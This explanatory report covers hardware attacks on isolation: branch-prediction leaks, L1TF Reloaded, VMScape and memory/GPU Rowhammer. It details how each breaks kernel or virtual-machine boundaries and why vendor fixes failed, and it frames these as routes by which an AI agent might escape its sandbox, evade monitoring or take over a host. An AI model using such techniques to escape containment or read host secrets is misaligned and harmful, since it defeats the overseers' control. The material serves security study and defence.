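The Arrow Lake result was surprising because earlier work had found that Intel's hardware setting completely turned off history-based prediction in the kernel. The same test on Raptor Lake, an older Intel processor with the same setting, produced no wrong predictions. Intel seems to have built the feature differently in the two generations, and someone who checks only that the setting is on would not see the difference.

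#### From wrong predictions to a password file

Trujillo and Yan built a complete attack only on Zen 2, against a Linux 6.14 kernel with no code added to help them. Linux places the kernel and other data at random locations in memory, so the first stage had to find them. It succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of about nine minutes.

The attack could then read any kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, about a thousandth the speed of Branch Privilege Injection. The researchers measured this rate on 4,096 bytes of random data, which would take about twelve and a half minutes to read. Accuracy was 92 percent, so an attacker would have to read a key more than once to be sure of it.

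The researchers used the attack to search for the file where Linux keeps password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords). They found the file in five of ten attempts and could then read it. Runs averaged 18 minutes. An attacker with the hashes still has to work out the passwords, which may be impossible if they are strong.

The attack used all eight of the machine's cores, so the operator of a shared server could slow it down by limiting each customer to one or two cores, and might notice it by monitoring processor use. But the program needed no special privileges, and its 50 percent success rate is only a small obstacle because an attacker can try again.

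#### How AMD, Intel and Arm responded

The researchers told AMD and Intel about the attack in February 2026, and both confirmed the behavior. AMD chose to fix it, and two of its engineers wrote a change to Linux that detects when an interrupt has landed inside Safe RET. The kernel then adjusts its state as if Safe RET had finished and skips the exposed return instruction.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to "the Linux implementation" of Safe RET. It says the researcher demonstrated the behavior on Zen 1 and Zen 2, although the paper reports tests on Zen 2 and Zen 4. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the bulletin gave no patch or kernel version, so an administrator could not use it to check whether a machine was safe. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026) lists the flaw under that number in the public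 vulnerability catalogue and rates it medium severity.

This small repair reached Linux 6.1, an older kernel series that is still maintained, on August 6, according to *ChangeLog 6.1.181* (2026). In the 6.6 series, the maintainers withdrew their first version of the fix on August 7 because it was "incorrect" and replaced it, according to *ChangeLog 6.6.150* (2026).

Intel paid the researchers a bonus but decided no new fix was needed. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) argues that the behavior belongs to the same family as Branch History Injection, that existing guidance covers it, and that nobody has shown a complete attack on an Intel processor. The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in that guidance. Trujillo and Yan add that Linux's default protections on Intel chips do not stop interrupt injection.

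Intel is right that a complete attack would need more. The attacker would have to find suitable code at a place where the kernel already jumps, and control the right registers at that moment. But Branch History Injection also seemed incomplete until InSpectre Gadget found the necessary code in the kernel. Trujillo and Yan cite that work as their reason for thinking a complete attack on Intel is possible. Intel's position is a reasonable judgment of today's risk, but it leaves a known gap open and depends on nobody completing the attack.

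The researchers told Arm about the attack in April, and it also declined to act. It classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. It later told The Hacker News that some of its processors might show aspects of the behavior, but that an attacker would not directly control where execution went.

A fix for Intel chips would also be harder to design. The obvious approach, cleaning the predictor a second time when the interrupt ends, should work on AMD. On Intel, the attack depends on the history being the same on two occasions, so a routine that always resets it to the same value could make the attack more reliable. The history barrier that Intel added after Training Solo should help on newer chips, judging by its description. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel would make the system unresponsive.

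### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive the code

TONTOU attacks the branch predictor just after it has been cleaned. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), from the VUSec security group at VU Amsterdam, describes a situation in which nobody had thought to clean it.

Just-in-time compilers generate machine code while a program is running. Web browsers use them to speed up the scripts in web pages, and the Linux kernel uses one for BPF filters. These compilers often delete old code and write new code in the same memory. The processor runs the new instructions, but it doesn't necessarily discard the predictions it learned from the old ones. An outdated prediction can then send it into the middle of the new code, at a point where no program should ever start, and it may skip earlier checks that normally protect that code.

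VUSec built two complete attacks, both on the Linux kernel's compiler for cBPF filters. The main attack read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second on a modern Intel processor, despite all the enabled protections. It recovered the administrator's password hash, which took three to five minutes on a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026). VUSec also bypassed an optional kernel setting that scrambles the constants in compiled filters to make this kind of attack harder.

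OpenNET reports that Linux also uses cBPF for seccomp, the system-call filter that containers commonly rely on. The attack therefore used a part of the kernel that is partly meant to make sandboxes safer.

The results for other software were less complete. In Firefox, VUSec built a proof of concept in which the old predictions survived on Intel chips, and estimated that it could leak tens of bytes per second. A real web page would need further work to use this in an attack. The group also studied GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, whose strictest sandbox has specific protection against Spectre. They managed to place new code where old code had been, but GraalVM's own background activity erased the predictions before they could be used. VUSec does not think this obstacle is fundamental. Kovacs lists Intel, AMD and Arm processors as exposed, but only the Intel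 attack on Linux has been shown to steal data.

The processor makers replied that the flush command already existed and that software should use it. Linux now flushes the predictor on every core before a new BPF program occupies memory where an earlier one ran, and it tries to avoid such reuse. Red Hat's *Bug 2507218 (CVE-2026-64507)* (2026) notes that the kernel skips the flush if it already uses retpoline to start these programs. In *Backports available* (2026), Intel engineer Gupta told Linux distributors about versions of the fix for older kernels two months before VUSec published.

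Oracle changed GraalVM to put compiled code at random locations. Mozilla regards running different sites in separate processes as Firefox's main defense, but VUSec says Mozilla has not fully deployed this.

The Linux attack appears not to require administrator rights. VUSec used cBPF rather than eBPF, and a comment on Red Hat's own bug page describes the attacker as unprivileged. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64508*, an entry for a closely related flaw in the same compiler, however, concludes that an attacker would need administrator rights because Red Hat's default settings bar ordinary users from eBPF. Turning off eBPF was also the early response to Branch History Injection, where it likewise blocked one route of attack but left others open.

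The new protection works only if the flush it depends on works. Wikner's microcode bug and Branch Privilege Injection each let predictions survive that flush on Intel chips. A machine with the latest kernel but outdated microcode may therefore have less protection than its software reports.

### Why the fixes failed, and which have held

Some of these fixes worked as designed but failed because the designers were wrong about what the processor could do. Others were sound but covered too few cases. A few were sound and covered enough cases, but the makers built them incorrectly.

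| Fix | What its designers relied on | What showed otherwise | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Processors predict returns only from the return stack | Retbleed | Wrong assumption |
| AMD's shared return | A predictor cleaned on kernel entry stays clean | Inception | Wrong assumption |
| Clearing or separating the history | False history comes from outside the kernel | Training Solo | Wrong assumption |
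| Safe RET | Nothing interferes between cleaning and use | TONTOU | Wrong assumption |
| eIBRS | Separating destinations is enough | Branch History Injection | Incomplete coverage |
| Closing eBPF to ordinary users | Attackers have to supply their own code | InSpectre Gadget | Incomplete coverage |
| Flushing the predictor at known boundaries | Deleted code leaves no usable predictions | Branch Target Reuse | Incomplete coverage |
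| eIBRS | The processor labels every prediction correctly | Branch Privilege Injection | Faulty implementation |
| The flush command | The flush removes every prediction | Wikner's 2024 attack | Faulty implementation |

Some of these labels are debatable, since a fix with incomplete coverage usually rests on a mistaken belief about what needs covering. AMD would probably also dispute the label for Safe RET, because AMD attributes the fault to Linux's implementation. The evidence favors Trujillo and Yan's view that the assumption itself was wrong, because interrupts also caused wrong predictions on Intel chips. Those chips use quite different fixes, so a bug in the Linux code for Safe RET could not explain their wrong predictions.

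A faulty implementation of a fix can be serious, but the maker can often correct it without changing the design, as Intel did with microcode. Many fixes may share a wrong assumption, so that one discovery weakens several of them. A wrong assumption is also harder to test for. An operator can confirm that Safe RET is installed and running correctly, but the kernel will still be exposed if the reasoning behind Safe RET is mistaken.

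Performance helps explain why the makers keep choosing narrow fixes. Linux could drop Safe RET and flush the whole predictor every time a program enters the kernel, but Trujillo and Yan describe the performance penalty as hefty. Flushing only in selected situations slows the machine much less, and the VMScape researchers found that it had minimal impact in common use. Because this approach leaves the predictor alone the rest of the time, somebody has to identify every situation in which a flush is necessary.

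The most durable approach so far has been to stop predicting branches, as newer AMD processors do for indirect jumps and calls in the kernel. Trujillo and Yan left AMD out of that part of their experiments because there was no such prediction to attack. The protection does not extend to returns, which Inception and TONTOU successfully attacked on older AMD chips.

Several other fixes still help. Linux developers trust retpoline enough to skip the new BPF flush where retpoline is in use, although Trujillo and Yan think interrupts could in theory disturb it too. Intel's hardware separation of branch history withstood interrupt injection on Raptor Lake. With the 2025 microcode, eIBRS again prevents attackers from directly planting predictions, as it was designed to, at least against the methods the ETH group tried.

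The repairs to Safe RET and to the BPF compiler date from the summer of 2026, and it is too early to judge them. The flaw behind Branch Privilege Injection was in Intel's processors for more than six years before anyone published it, so a few months without a new attack are weak evidence that either repair is sound.

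## L1TF and VMScape: virtual machines reading their host

Most of the attacks on branch prediction let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. A developer who doesn't want to rely on a shared kernel can put an AI agent in a virtual machine, as DeepSeek and AISI do for their riskier work. Containment then depends on the boundary between the virtual machine and its host.

Horn read a host's memory from a guest in 2018, but the host ran a specific outdated version of the Linux kernel. Two attacks published in 2025 worked under more ordinary conditions. One used L1TF, an Intel flaw from 2018 that cloud companies thought they had dealt with, to steal a key on Google's cloud. The other, VMScape, worked against standard Linux virtualization software in its default configuration.

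### L1TF: a translation the processor skipped

Fully virtualized guests had been better protected against Meltdown because each had its own hardware-supported memory tables. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) did affect those guests, because in one situation the processor didn't check the hypervisor's tables.

The processor translates a guest's memory addresses twice. The guest's kernel keeps a table that converts a program's address into a physical location, using the guest's own numbering. The hypervisor keeps a second table that converts that number into a real location on the host. For example, the guest's table might point to location 12, which the hypervisor's table converts to location 340 on the host. The hypervisor can let the guest write anything in its own table because the second table leads only to memory that the hypervisor has given that guest.

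A kernel can also mark an entry in its table as not present, such as when it has moved the data to disk. If a program uses such an entry, the processor stops translating and reports a fault. Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* explains that the processor may still speculatively compute a physical address from the entry. If data from that address is in the L1 data cache, the processor may pass it to later instructions. Intel warned hypervisor developers that this speculative access skips the second translation. The processor therefore looks for location 12 on the host, and the data there could belong to the hypervisor or to another customer.

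Microsoft (2018) attributed L1TF to an optimization in how the processor translates addresses. As with Meltdown, the discarded data leaves a trace that the attacker can detect.

The attack could reach only what was in the L1 data cache at that moment. This is the smallest and fastest cache, and on these chips it holds 32 kilobytes. But everything that runs on a core, including the hypervisor, shares that core's L1 data cache. With hyperthreading, two guests can use it at the same time.

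The researchers who found the flaw in January 2018 called it Foreshadow. They first used it against SGX enclaves, regions of memory that Intel designed to be unreadable even to the operating system. Intel investigated and found that the flaw also exposed memory outside enclaves. According to the researchers' website, foreshadowattack.eu, a wider version of the attack could read memory belonging to the kernel and to other customers' virtual machines. Intel's processors up to the Coffee Lake generation have the flaw, and newer ones have a hardware fix.

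### Flushing, core scheduling and switching off shared cores

Cloud companies could not replace all their processors at once. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues write in *Rain* that the only other complete fix was to turn off the hardware support for the second table, which would have slowed virtual machines too much to be practical. Operators instead tried to keep sensitive data out of the cache whenever a guest could read the cache.

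Hypervisors began flushing the L1 data cache before starting or resuming a guest, which removes whatever the hypervisor or the previous guest left there. The flush does not protect a second guest running on the same core at the same time, because that guest keeps putting its own data in the cache.

Switching off hyperthreading solves that problem but greatly reduces performance. Many operators chose core scheduling, which lets two virtual machines share a core only if each is trusted not to attack the other. In practice, the two virtual processors running side by side on a core belong to the same virtual machine.

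Core scheduling still leaves the hypervisor exposed. Whenever a guest needs the hypervisor's help, the hypervisor runs on that guest's core, possibly while the guest's other virtual processor is still running there. A stricter version of core scheduling stops the second virtual processor until the hypervisor has finished, but it is slow. Hertogh and colleagues compared what L1TF can still reach under each arrangement.

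| Protection | Can a guest read other guests? | Can a guest read the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing the cache | Yes | Yes |
| Flushing and core scheduling | No | Yes |
| Flushing and strict core scheduling | No | No |
| Flushing and no hyperthreading | No | No |

The table applies to hosts that flush the cache every time a guest starts or resumes. Linux can skip the flush if only kernel code checked by its developers has run since the last flush. A guest can then still read some host data, even with hyperthreading off.

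In August 2018, AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* announced that Amazon had added protections to every host in EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, and that customers did not need to do anything about the hosts. In *Address Space Isolation (ASI)*, Weisse, Shahid and colleagues at Google described the existing defenses against speculative attacks as either high in overhead or incomplete. They listed the host's own credentials and customers' data among the things an attacker could steal.

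Operators who chose flushing and core scheduling knew that a guest could still read its host in principle. The hypervisor usually runs only briefly before returning control to the guest, and Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit such a short window in practice. Nobody publicly reported a realistic attack on a commercial cloud for the next seven years.

### Two old flaws combined

L1TF Reloaded, an attack from the VUSec group in Amsterdam, combined L1TF with a form of Spectre that developers had considered harmless.

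In the first form of Spectre, the victim's code reads a secret from beyond the end of a list and then uses it in a way that leaves a trace in the cache. Researchers call code that does only the first step half-Spectre code. It is extremely common, since it does little more than check that a number is within range and look up the matching item. Developers didn't worry much about it because the processor discards the secret without revealing it.

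Half-Spectre code does, however, bring the secret into the L1 data cache, where L1TF can read it. L1TF had been manageable because it could read only what happened to be in the cache, but that limit no longer protected the rest of the host's memory. Hertogh and colleagues found suitable code in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor. Flushing the cache didn't help because the secret arrived after the flush. Core scheduling didn't help either, because it lets a customer's own virtual processors share a core even when the hypervisor is bringing data into that core's cache on the customer's behalf.

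Hertogh and colleagues cite earlier researchers who described the same combination for Xen, another hypervisor, and one who demonstrated it on Linux using vulnerable code he had added himself. In 2020 Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre code it could find from KVM, but the piece that VUSec used was still there five years later.

#### What the attack read on Google's and Amazon's clouds

The researchers rented virtual machines from Amazon and Google through ordinary customer accounts. Both companies had agreed to the tests but gave no inside information about their systems. To avoid exposing anyone else's data, the researchers rented whole physical machines and ran both the attacker and the victims themselves. The companies confirmed that these machines used the same hardware and software as machines that several customers share.

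A real attacker who wanted a particular company's data would first have to get a virtual machine on the same host as that company, and the researchers didn't test how hard that would be.

On Google's cloud, the attack stole the private key of a web server running in another virtual machine. Anyone who has this key can impersonate the website. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took an average of 14.2 hours. About three quarters of that time went on the first step, finding a starting point in the host's memory, which took from half an hour to three days depending on luck. Reading the key took less than half an hour. VUSec also showed that the attacker could list the other virtual machines on the host and see which programs they were running.

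The attack succeeded in all ten runs on a busy machine, taking an average of 15.2 hours. The researchers tested this because skeptics had argued that attacks like this would fail under such conditions. They added three virtual machines that constantly used the cache, the disk and the network, and sent the victim's web server 100 requests per second.

The attack read about one byte per second. About 95 percent of the bytes were correct on a standard Linux host and on Amazon's cloud, but only about half were correct on Google's cloud, because of a defense that Google has not made public. The attack still succeeded there, so the defense at most delayed it.

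Amazon's cloud also ran on a vulnerable Intel chip with the vulnerable code in its hypervisor, and the researchers could read the host's memory there too. They found two other virtual machines running but could not read any of their data. Amazon had removed the guests' memory from the hypervisor's page tables, so the attack could not make the hypervisor fetch it. KPTI protects the Linux kernel from Meltdown in much the same way. The researchers did not check whether guests' data could still be found elsewhere, such as in the buffers for disk and network traffic.

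AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of designing against whole classes of problem even if nobody knows a practical way to exploit them. The two clouds fared differently in this test because of that policy. Both companies had flushing and core scheduling, but only Amazon had limited what an attacker would find if those failed.

The researchers worked on the two clouds for several months, and neither company's systems detected the attacks, although Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. The attack causes no errors or crashes that would raise an alarm, so an operator who hopes to catch an agent by its hours of steady processor use would have to look for that pattern.

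#### How the companies responded

The researchers reported the attack to Amazon and Google in May 2025. They made it public on August 11 at a Dutch hacker conference, in a talk titled *Spectre in the real world* (2025). Linux adopted their patch, which removes the vulnerable code from KVM, and both companies installed it.

Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* reports that Google paid a reward of $151,515, the first at the highest level of its cloud program. Google also deployed address space isolation, the defense that Weisse and colleagues had proposed, on its processors that are vulnerable to L1TF. With this defense, the hypervisor normally works from tables that leave out sensitive memory. It switches to the full tables, and applies the protections that slow the system,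 only when it needs that memory.

Saidi said in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the attack did not put guest data at risk on Nitro, Amazon's virtualization system. This agrees with the researchers' findings. Amazon paid for part of the research, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025).

Removing one piece of code from KVM leaves L1TF in the chips. Any other half-Spectre code in a hypervisor could make the attack possible again, and Hertogh and colleagues say no existing tool can find all of it. A provider that has only installed the patch is therefore less protected than one that also keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's tables.

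Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many vulnerable processors are still in use. The researchers estimated from public catalogs that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types might have them. Other providers may be exposed too. CyberScoop quotes the researchers as saying that clouds are more at risk than personal computers because they provide "remote code execution as a service". A company that gives an AI agent a place to run its own code provides much the same service.

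### VMScape: the program the fixes left out

VMScape exploits a new flaw. Researchers at ETH Zurich, two of whom had also worked on Branch Privilege Injection, systematically checked how well processors keep the branch predictions of guests and hosts apart. They found that predictions could cross between guest and host in a way that the fixes for Spectre variant 2 had not covered.

A hypervisor on Linux usually combines KVM, which runs inside the host's kernel, with QEMU, an ordinary program on the host that emulates the guest's devices. When a guest uses its disk or network card, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to KVM, which often passes the request to QEMU.

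The earlier fixes protected KVM, because hardware stopped a guest's predictions from affecting the host's kernel. They also protected ordinary programs from one another, because Linux could flush the branch predictor when it switched between processes. QEMU is an ordinary program, so it seemed to be covered too.

But a guest runs as part of its QEMU process. When control passes from the guest through KVM to QEMU, Linux does not switch processes, so it did not flush the predictor. Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* gives this as the reason the older protection was insufficient. AMD's Zen processors did not provide the missing protection in hardware. According to the researchers' summary quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *Re*, the Zen branch predictor cannot distinguish a guest from its host. The guest's predictions could therefore make QEMU briefly run the wrong code, and the guest could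 use this to read QEMU's memory.

The researchers built the complete attack on an AMD Zen 4 host with an unmodified copy of QEMU, and it read 32 bytes per second. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* quotes their figure of 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, to locate and read a disk encryption key. SC Media's *Cloud secrets exposed by CPU-targeting VMScape attack* puts the time at under 13 minutes and reports that 98.7 percent of the bytes were correct but only 43 percent of attempts succeeded. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, an attacker would need about 40 minutes on average, based on the 18-minute figure.

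The abstract republished by Semiconductor Engineering lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected. Linux developers also list several other Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer, and processors from the Chinese company Hygon. On the newer Intel chips, the concern is that a guest's branch history could influence QEMU, as in Branch History Injection. The researchers demonstrated stealing a key only on AMD processors.

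#### What QEMU's memory contains

VMScape reaches much less than L1TF Reloaded did on Google's cloud. Each guest normally has its own QEMU process, and Linux can still flush the predictor when it switches to another process. The attack therefore mainly exposes the process that serves the attacker's own guest. The harm depends on what the operator keeps in that process. It may hold a disk encryption key, for example, if the host encrypts the guest's disk without giving the guest the key. A password kept in a separate host program would be harder to reach.

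Linux's developers warn that an ordinary program inside the guest might also use the attack to read the guest's own kernel through QEMU, which can access the guest's memory. This matters to an operator who runs an agent and trusted monitoring software in the same virtual machine.

Firecracker, Amazon's replacement for QEMU, depended on the same incomplete protection because it also runs as an ordinary program on top of KVM. The published attack targets QEMU, and adapting it to Firecracker would require finding suitable code in a much smaller program.

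Xen was not affected because of its design. Olivier Lambert, quoted by Solar Designer, says that a Xen guest passes its requests to the management software through a queue. The management software is less likely to run on the same core immediately after the guest, and it does not have unrestricted access to the host's memory. For VMware's and Microsoft's hypervisors, the ETH group said only that it trusted the vendors to have dealt with the problem.

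#### The fix and its cost

The researchers reported VMScape in June 2025, and Linux developers released a fix on September 11. The kernel now tracks whether a guest has run and, if so, flushes the branch predictor before QEMU runs again. If KVM handles the guest's request itself, QEMU does not run and the kernel skips the flush.

Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports that the mitigation slows light workloads by about 1 percent and guests that use the disk or network heavily by 5 percent or more. The slowdown is larger for those guests because they call on QEMU more often. It should be close to 1 percent for an agent's sandbox that spends most of its time waiting for the next command.

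In notes reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-40300* (2025), the developers wrote that the first version of the fix could flush the predictor twice when once would do, and that they intended to improve this after the embargo ended. Gupta later proposed replacing the flush with a routine that clears the branch history. This would suit Intel chips on which only the history crosses from guest to host, but AMD's chips would still need the full flush.

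Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that the company's existing protections are enough and that Linux only had to apply them to programs such as QEMU. The fix does use the same flush command as before, so it fails if that command does, as happened on some Intel chips in 2024 and 2025.

Hyperthreading is a complication here too, because a guest running on one thread of a core may be able to influence QEMU on the other, and the flush happens at the wrong time to prevent this. On some processors, Linux needs a further setting to block it, and prints a warning on the host if that setting is missing. Linux does not check for VMScape inside a guest, so a company that runs its agents on rented virtual machines has to rely on the provider's assurance that the host is protected.

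### A flaw thought closed and a boundary left uncovered

| | L1TF Reloaded | VMScape |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Operators had fixed L1TF and half-Spectre separately, without considering them together | Linux did not flush the predictor between a guest and QEMU |
| Processors | Intel up to Coffee Lake | AMD Zen 1 to 5, and some Intel |
| What the guest could read | On Google, the host and other guests; on Amazon, the host only | Its own QEMU process |
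| Leak rate | About 1 byte per second | 32 bytes per second |
| Average or reported time to get a key | 14.2 hours | 18 minutes |
| Runs that succeeded | 25 of 28 | 43 percent |

Operators knew which data their protections against L1TF left exposed, and they accepted the risk because an attack looked too difficult. That judgment was reasonable in 2018, but it depended on how skilled attackers were and which other flaws were available, and both could change while the protections stayed the same. Operators can eliminate L1TF by buying newer processors.

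New hardware would not have helped against VMScape, which affected Zen 5, AMD's latest design at the time. Nobody had decided to accept this risk. Earlier fixes separated the kernel from its programs and the host from its guests, but did not properly handle a program on the host that works directly for a guest. This gap was harder to notice than to fix. Once the researchers pointed it out, the repair came quickly and reduced performance fairly little.

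The attacks also require different levels of access inside the guest. For L1TF Reloaded, the researchers had administrator rights in their own virtual machine and installed a modified kernel. An agent confined to an ordinary user account would first have to take over its guest's kernel. The ETH group describes VMScape's attacker as a "malicious guest user", so an ordinary account appears to be less of an obstacle to that attack.

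Neither attack let the guest run code on the host or change the host's memory. On Google's cloud, the attacker copied a key, but its code stayed inside its virtual machine. A disk encryption key is useless without access to the encrypted disk. Hertogh and colleagues point out that the contents of a host's memory can still help with a later attack, because they show where the kernel keeps its data, which makes a separate software bug easier to exploit. To escape the virtual machine, an attacker would still need such a bug or a stolen credential that the host accepts.

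## Rowhammer: changing memory across a boundary

Rowhammer lets a program change data as well as read it, whereas L1TF Reloaded and VMScape only let it read data. The program does this by flipping bits in memory that belongs to another program, another customer's virtual machine or the kernel. If the right bit flips, the program can take over the machine, so an AI agent that managed this would not need to steal a password first.

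### Why reading one row changes another

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a charge in a cell with a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine recharges every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and the memory has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation makes the cells in nearby rows leak a little faster. If a program activates one row often enough between two recharges, a cell in the next row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

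The memory management unit can't prevent Rowhammer, because the attacking program accesses only rows it is allowed to use. The unit's tables don't show which rows are physically next to each other.

Kim, Daly and colleagues described the effect in 2014 in *Flipping bits in memory without accessing them*. People first treated it as a reliability problem, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*. It has become easier to trigger in newer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 in a low-power version of DDR4.

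In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero used Rowhammer to gain kernel privileges. Many later attacks have targeted page tables, which are stored in the same DRAM as other data. A flipped bit can make an entry in the attacker's page table point to memory that holds page tables. The attacker can then edit its own permissions and reach the rest of the machine's memory.

An attacker has to find weak memory cells and then get the victim's data placed in them, which is often harder. Flip Feng Shui, a 2016 attack between virtual machines, did this using memory deduplication, which saves space by keeping one copy of any data that two guests both hold. A guest that tries to write to the shared copy gets a separate one, but a Rowhammer flip isn't a write, so the change also reached the other guest. Lin and colleagues report that the attack compromised cryptographic code in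 that guest. An operator can block this route by turning deduplication off.

### The defence inside the memory chip

Memory makers responded by building Target Row Refresh (TRR) into their chips, starting with DDR4. TRR watches for rows that a program activates unusually often and recharges their neighbours early. The makers presented TRR as the solution to Rowhammer but kept its workings secret, and the design differs between manufacturers and models.

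TRR can track only a few rows at a time. In 2020 the TRRespass attack showed that a program could exceed this limit by activating many rows, so that TRR missed some of the rows causing bit flips. Blacksmith, a later attack, produced up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte of DDR4 memory by activating some rows more often than others.

DDR5 memory came with a more advanced TRR. According to *Phoenix*, a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, the makers' secrecy about the new protections led many people to believe DDR5 had solved the problem. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich flipped bits in some DDR5 modules, though others withstood that attack.

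The following year, the Zurich group and Google published the attack the blog post is named after. Their paper, *Phoenix*, reports that the new TRR has far fewer blind spots than the old one, and that they are spread over many recharging cycles. To use them, an attack has to stay in step with thousands of those cycles, which earlier methods could not do. The Phoenix attack detects when it has fallen out of step and corrects itself.

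The attack flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules tested. On a desktop computer with default settings, the researchers' fastest attack gained full administrator control in 109 seconds. A typical attack could take longer.

Red Hot Cyber reports that all of the modules had flips suitable for attacking page tables. In 73 percent, there were flips that could corrupt a login key belonging to another virtual machine, and in 33 percent, there were flips that could alter sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux. To attack another customer, an attacker would also have to get the key into the right place.

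All 15 modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers explaining that working out even one company's protections took extensive effort. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* adds that the researchers used only one type of AMD system. The result is strong evidence against SK Hynix's version of TRR but much weaker evidence about its competitors' versions.

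Recharging the memory three times as often stopped Phoenix in tests but reduced performance by about 8.4 percent, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The faster rate would give attackers less time between recharges but would not remove the blind spots.

### What error-correcting memory can correct

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. The common version can correct one wrong bit in a block, and can detect two wrong bits but not correct them. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern in the check bits as a single error elsewhere in the block. The hardware then "corrects" a bit that was right, leaving four wrong bits and no warning.

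ECC works well against random faults, which seldom hit the same small block twice before the hardware repairs it, but an attacker can keep looking for a block with several weak cells. Researchers defeated ECC on DDR3 memory in 2019 and on DDR4 servers in 2025, so turning on ECC doesn't make a server immune to Rowhammer.

DDR5 chips have some built-in error correction (ECC), and Phoenix got past it. Google notes that servers also have ECC outside the memory chips, enabled by default. The 109-second demonstration was on a desktop, so it is poor evidence about how quickly the attack would work on a server with both layers.

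### GPUHammer: one bit and a ruined model

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. Until 2025 nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. The attack was difficult because the memory's layout was secret, each access took about four times as long as on an ordinary processor, and the frequent recharging left less time for an attack.

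Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, overcame these obstacles on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They found eight bit flips in four banks, or sections, which together make up about one percent of the card's memory.

They then attacked five image-recognition models that another user was running on the same card. One bit flip reduced the models' average accuracy from 71 percent to 0.08 percent. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.02 percent.

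A single bit can do this because of how computers store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each weight has an exponent, which sets its size like the power of ten in scientific notation. These models used 16-bit weights, and flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs the others.

The damage depended heavily on which bit flipped. Of the four flips the researchers tried on the models, two hit that bit, while the other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect on accuracy. None of the flips they had found could hit the equivalent bit in models with 32-bit weights. The published accuracies are the lowest from 50 attempts per model, although the average accuracy loss already passed 99 percent after eight attempts.

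The attack worked only if the attacker and victim shared a card and ECC was off. The researchers found no bit flips on two other cards, including the A100, a data center card which uses HBM, a different type of memory. NVIDIA urged customers to turn ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6 percent of the memory, which helps explain why people leave it off.

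### From damaging a model to controlling the host

Three attacks published in spring 2026 went further by changing the graphics card's own page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes the GDDRHammer researchers as saying their attack gave access to all of the main processor's memory, "resulting in complete compromise of the machine." GeForge had much the same result. Both attacks worked only if the operator had left the IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.

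The third attack worked with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) first took control of the A6000's memory. They used that control to steal cryptographic keys, copy a language model's weights and reduce image models' accuracy to zero by altering one instruction in a library the models used. They then corrupted data that NVIDIA's driver shares with the card. The driver runs in the host's kernel and trusted that data, so the researchers gained administrator control of the host. The IOMMU didn't stop this because the card is allowed to access the memory they changed.

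GPUBreach still required ECC to be off. This condition is realistic, because the researchers found two cloud providers renting such cards with ECC off by default. Google paid the researchers $600 for the finding, less than one percent of its reward for L1TF Reloaded.

In September 2026 the Toronto group published an attack that also got past ECC, in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The attack activated the damaging rows more often without triggering TRR. This caused far more flips, as the group's comparison for the A6000 shows.

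| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Strongest protection it overcame | What the attacker could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | TRR | Bits in another user's model |
| GeForge | 18 | TRR | The host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | TRR and the IOMMU | The host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | TRR | The host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | TRR, ECC and the IOMMU | The host |

With that many flips, some fall close enough together that ECC cannot correct them. The researchers hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it wrongly treated as corrected.

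A detected error shuts the card down, so no one can use it. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour. If recovery takes the 18 minutes typical of cloud machines, the card would be out of use for more than five hours a day.

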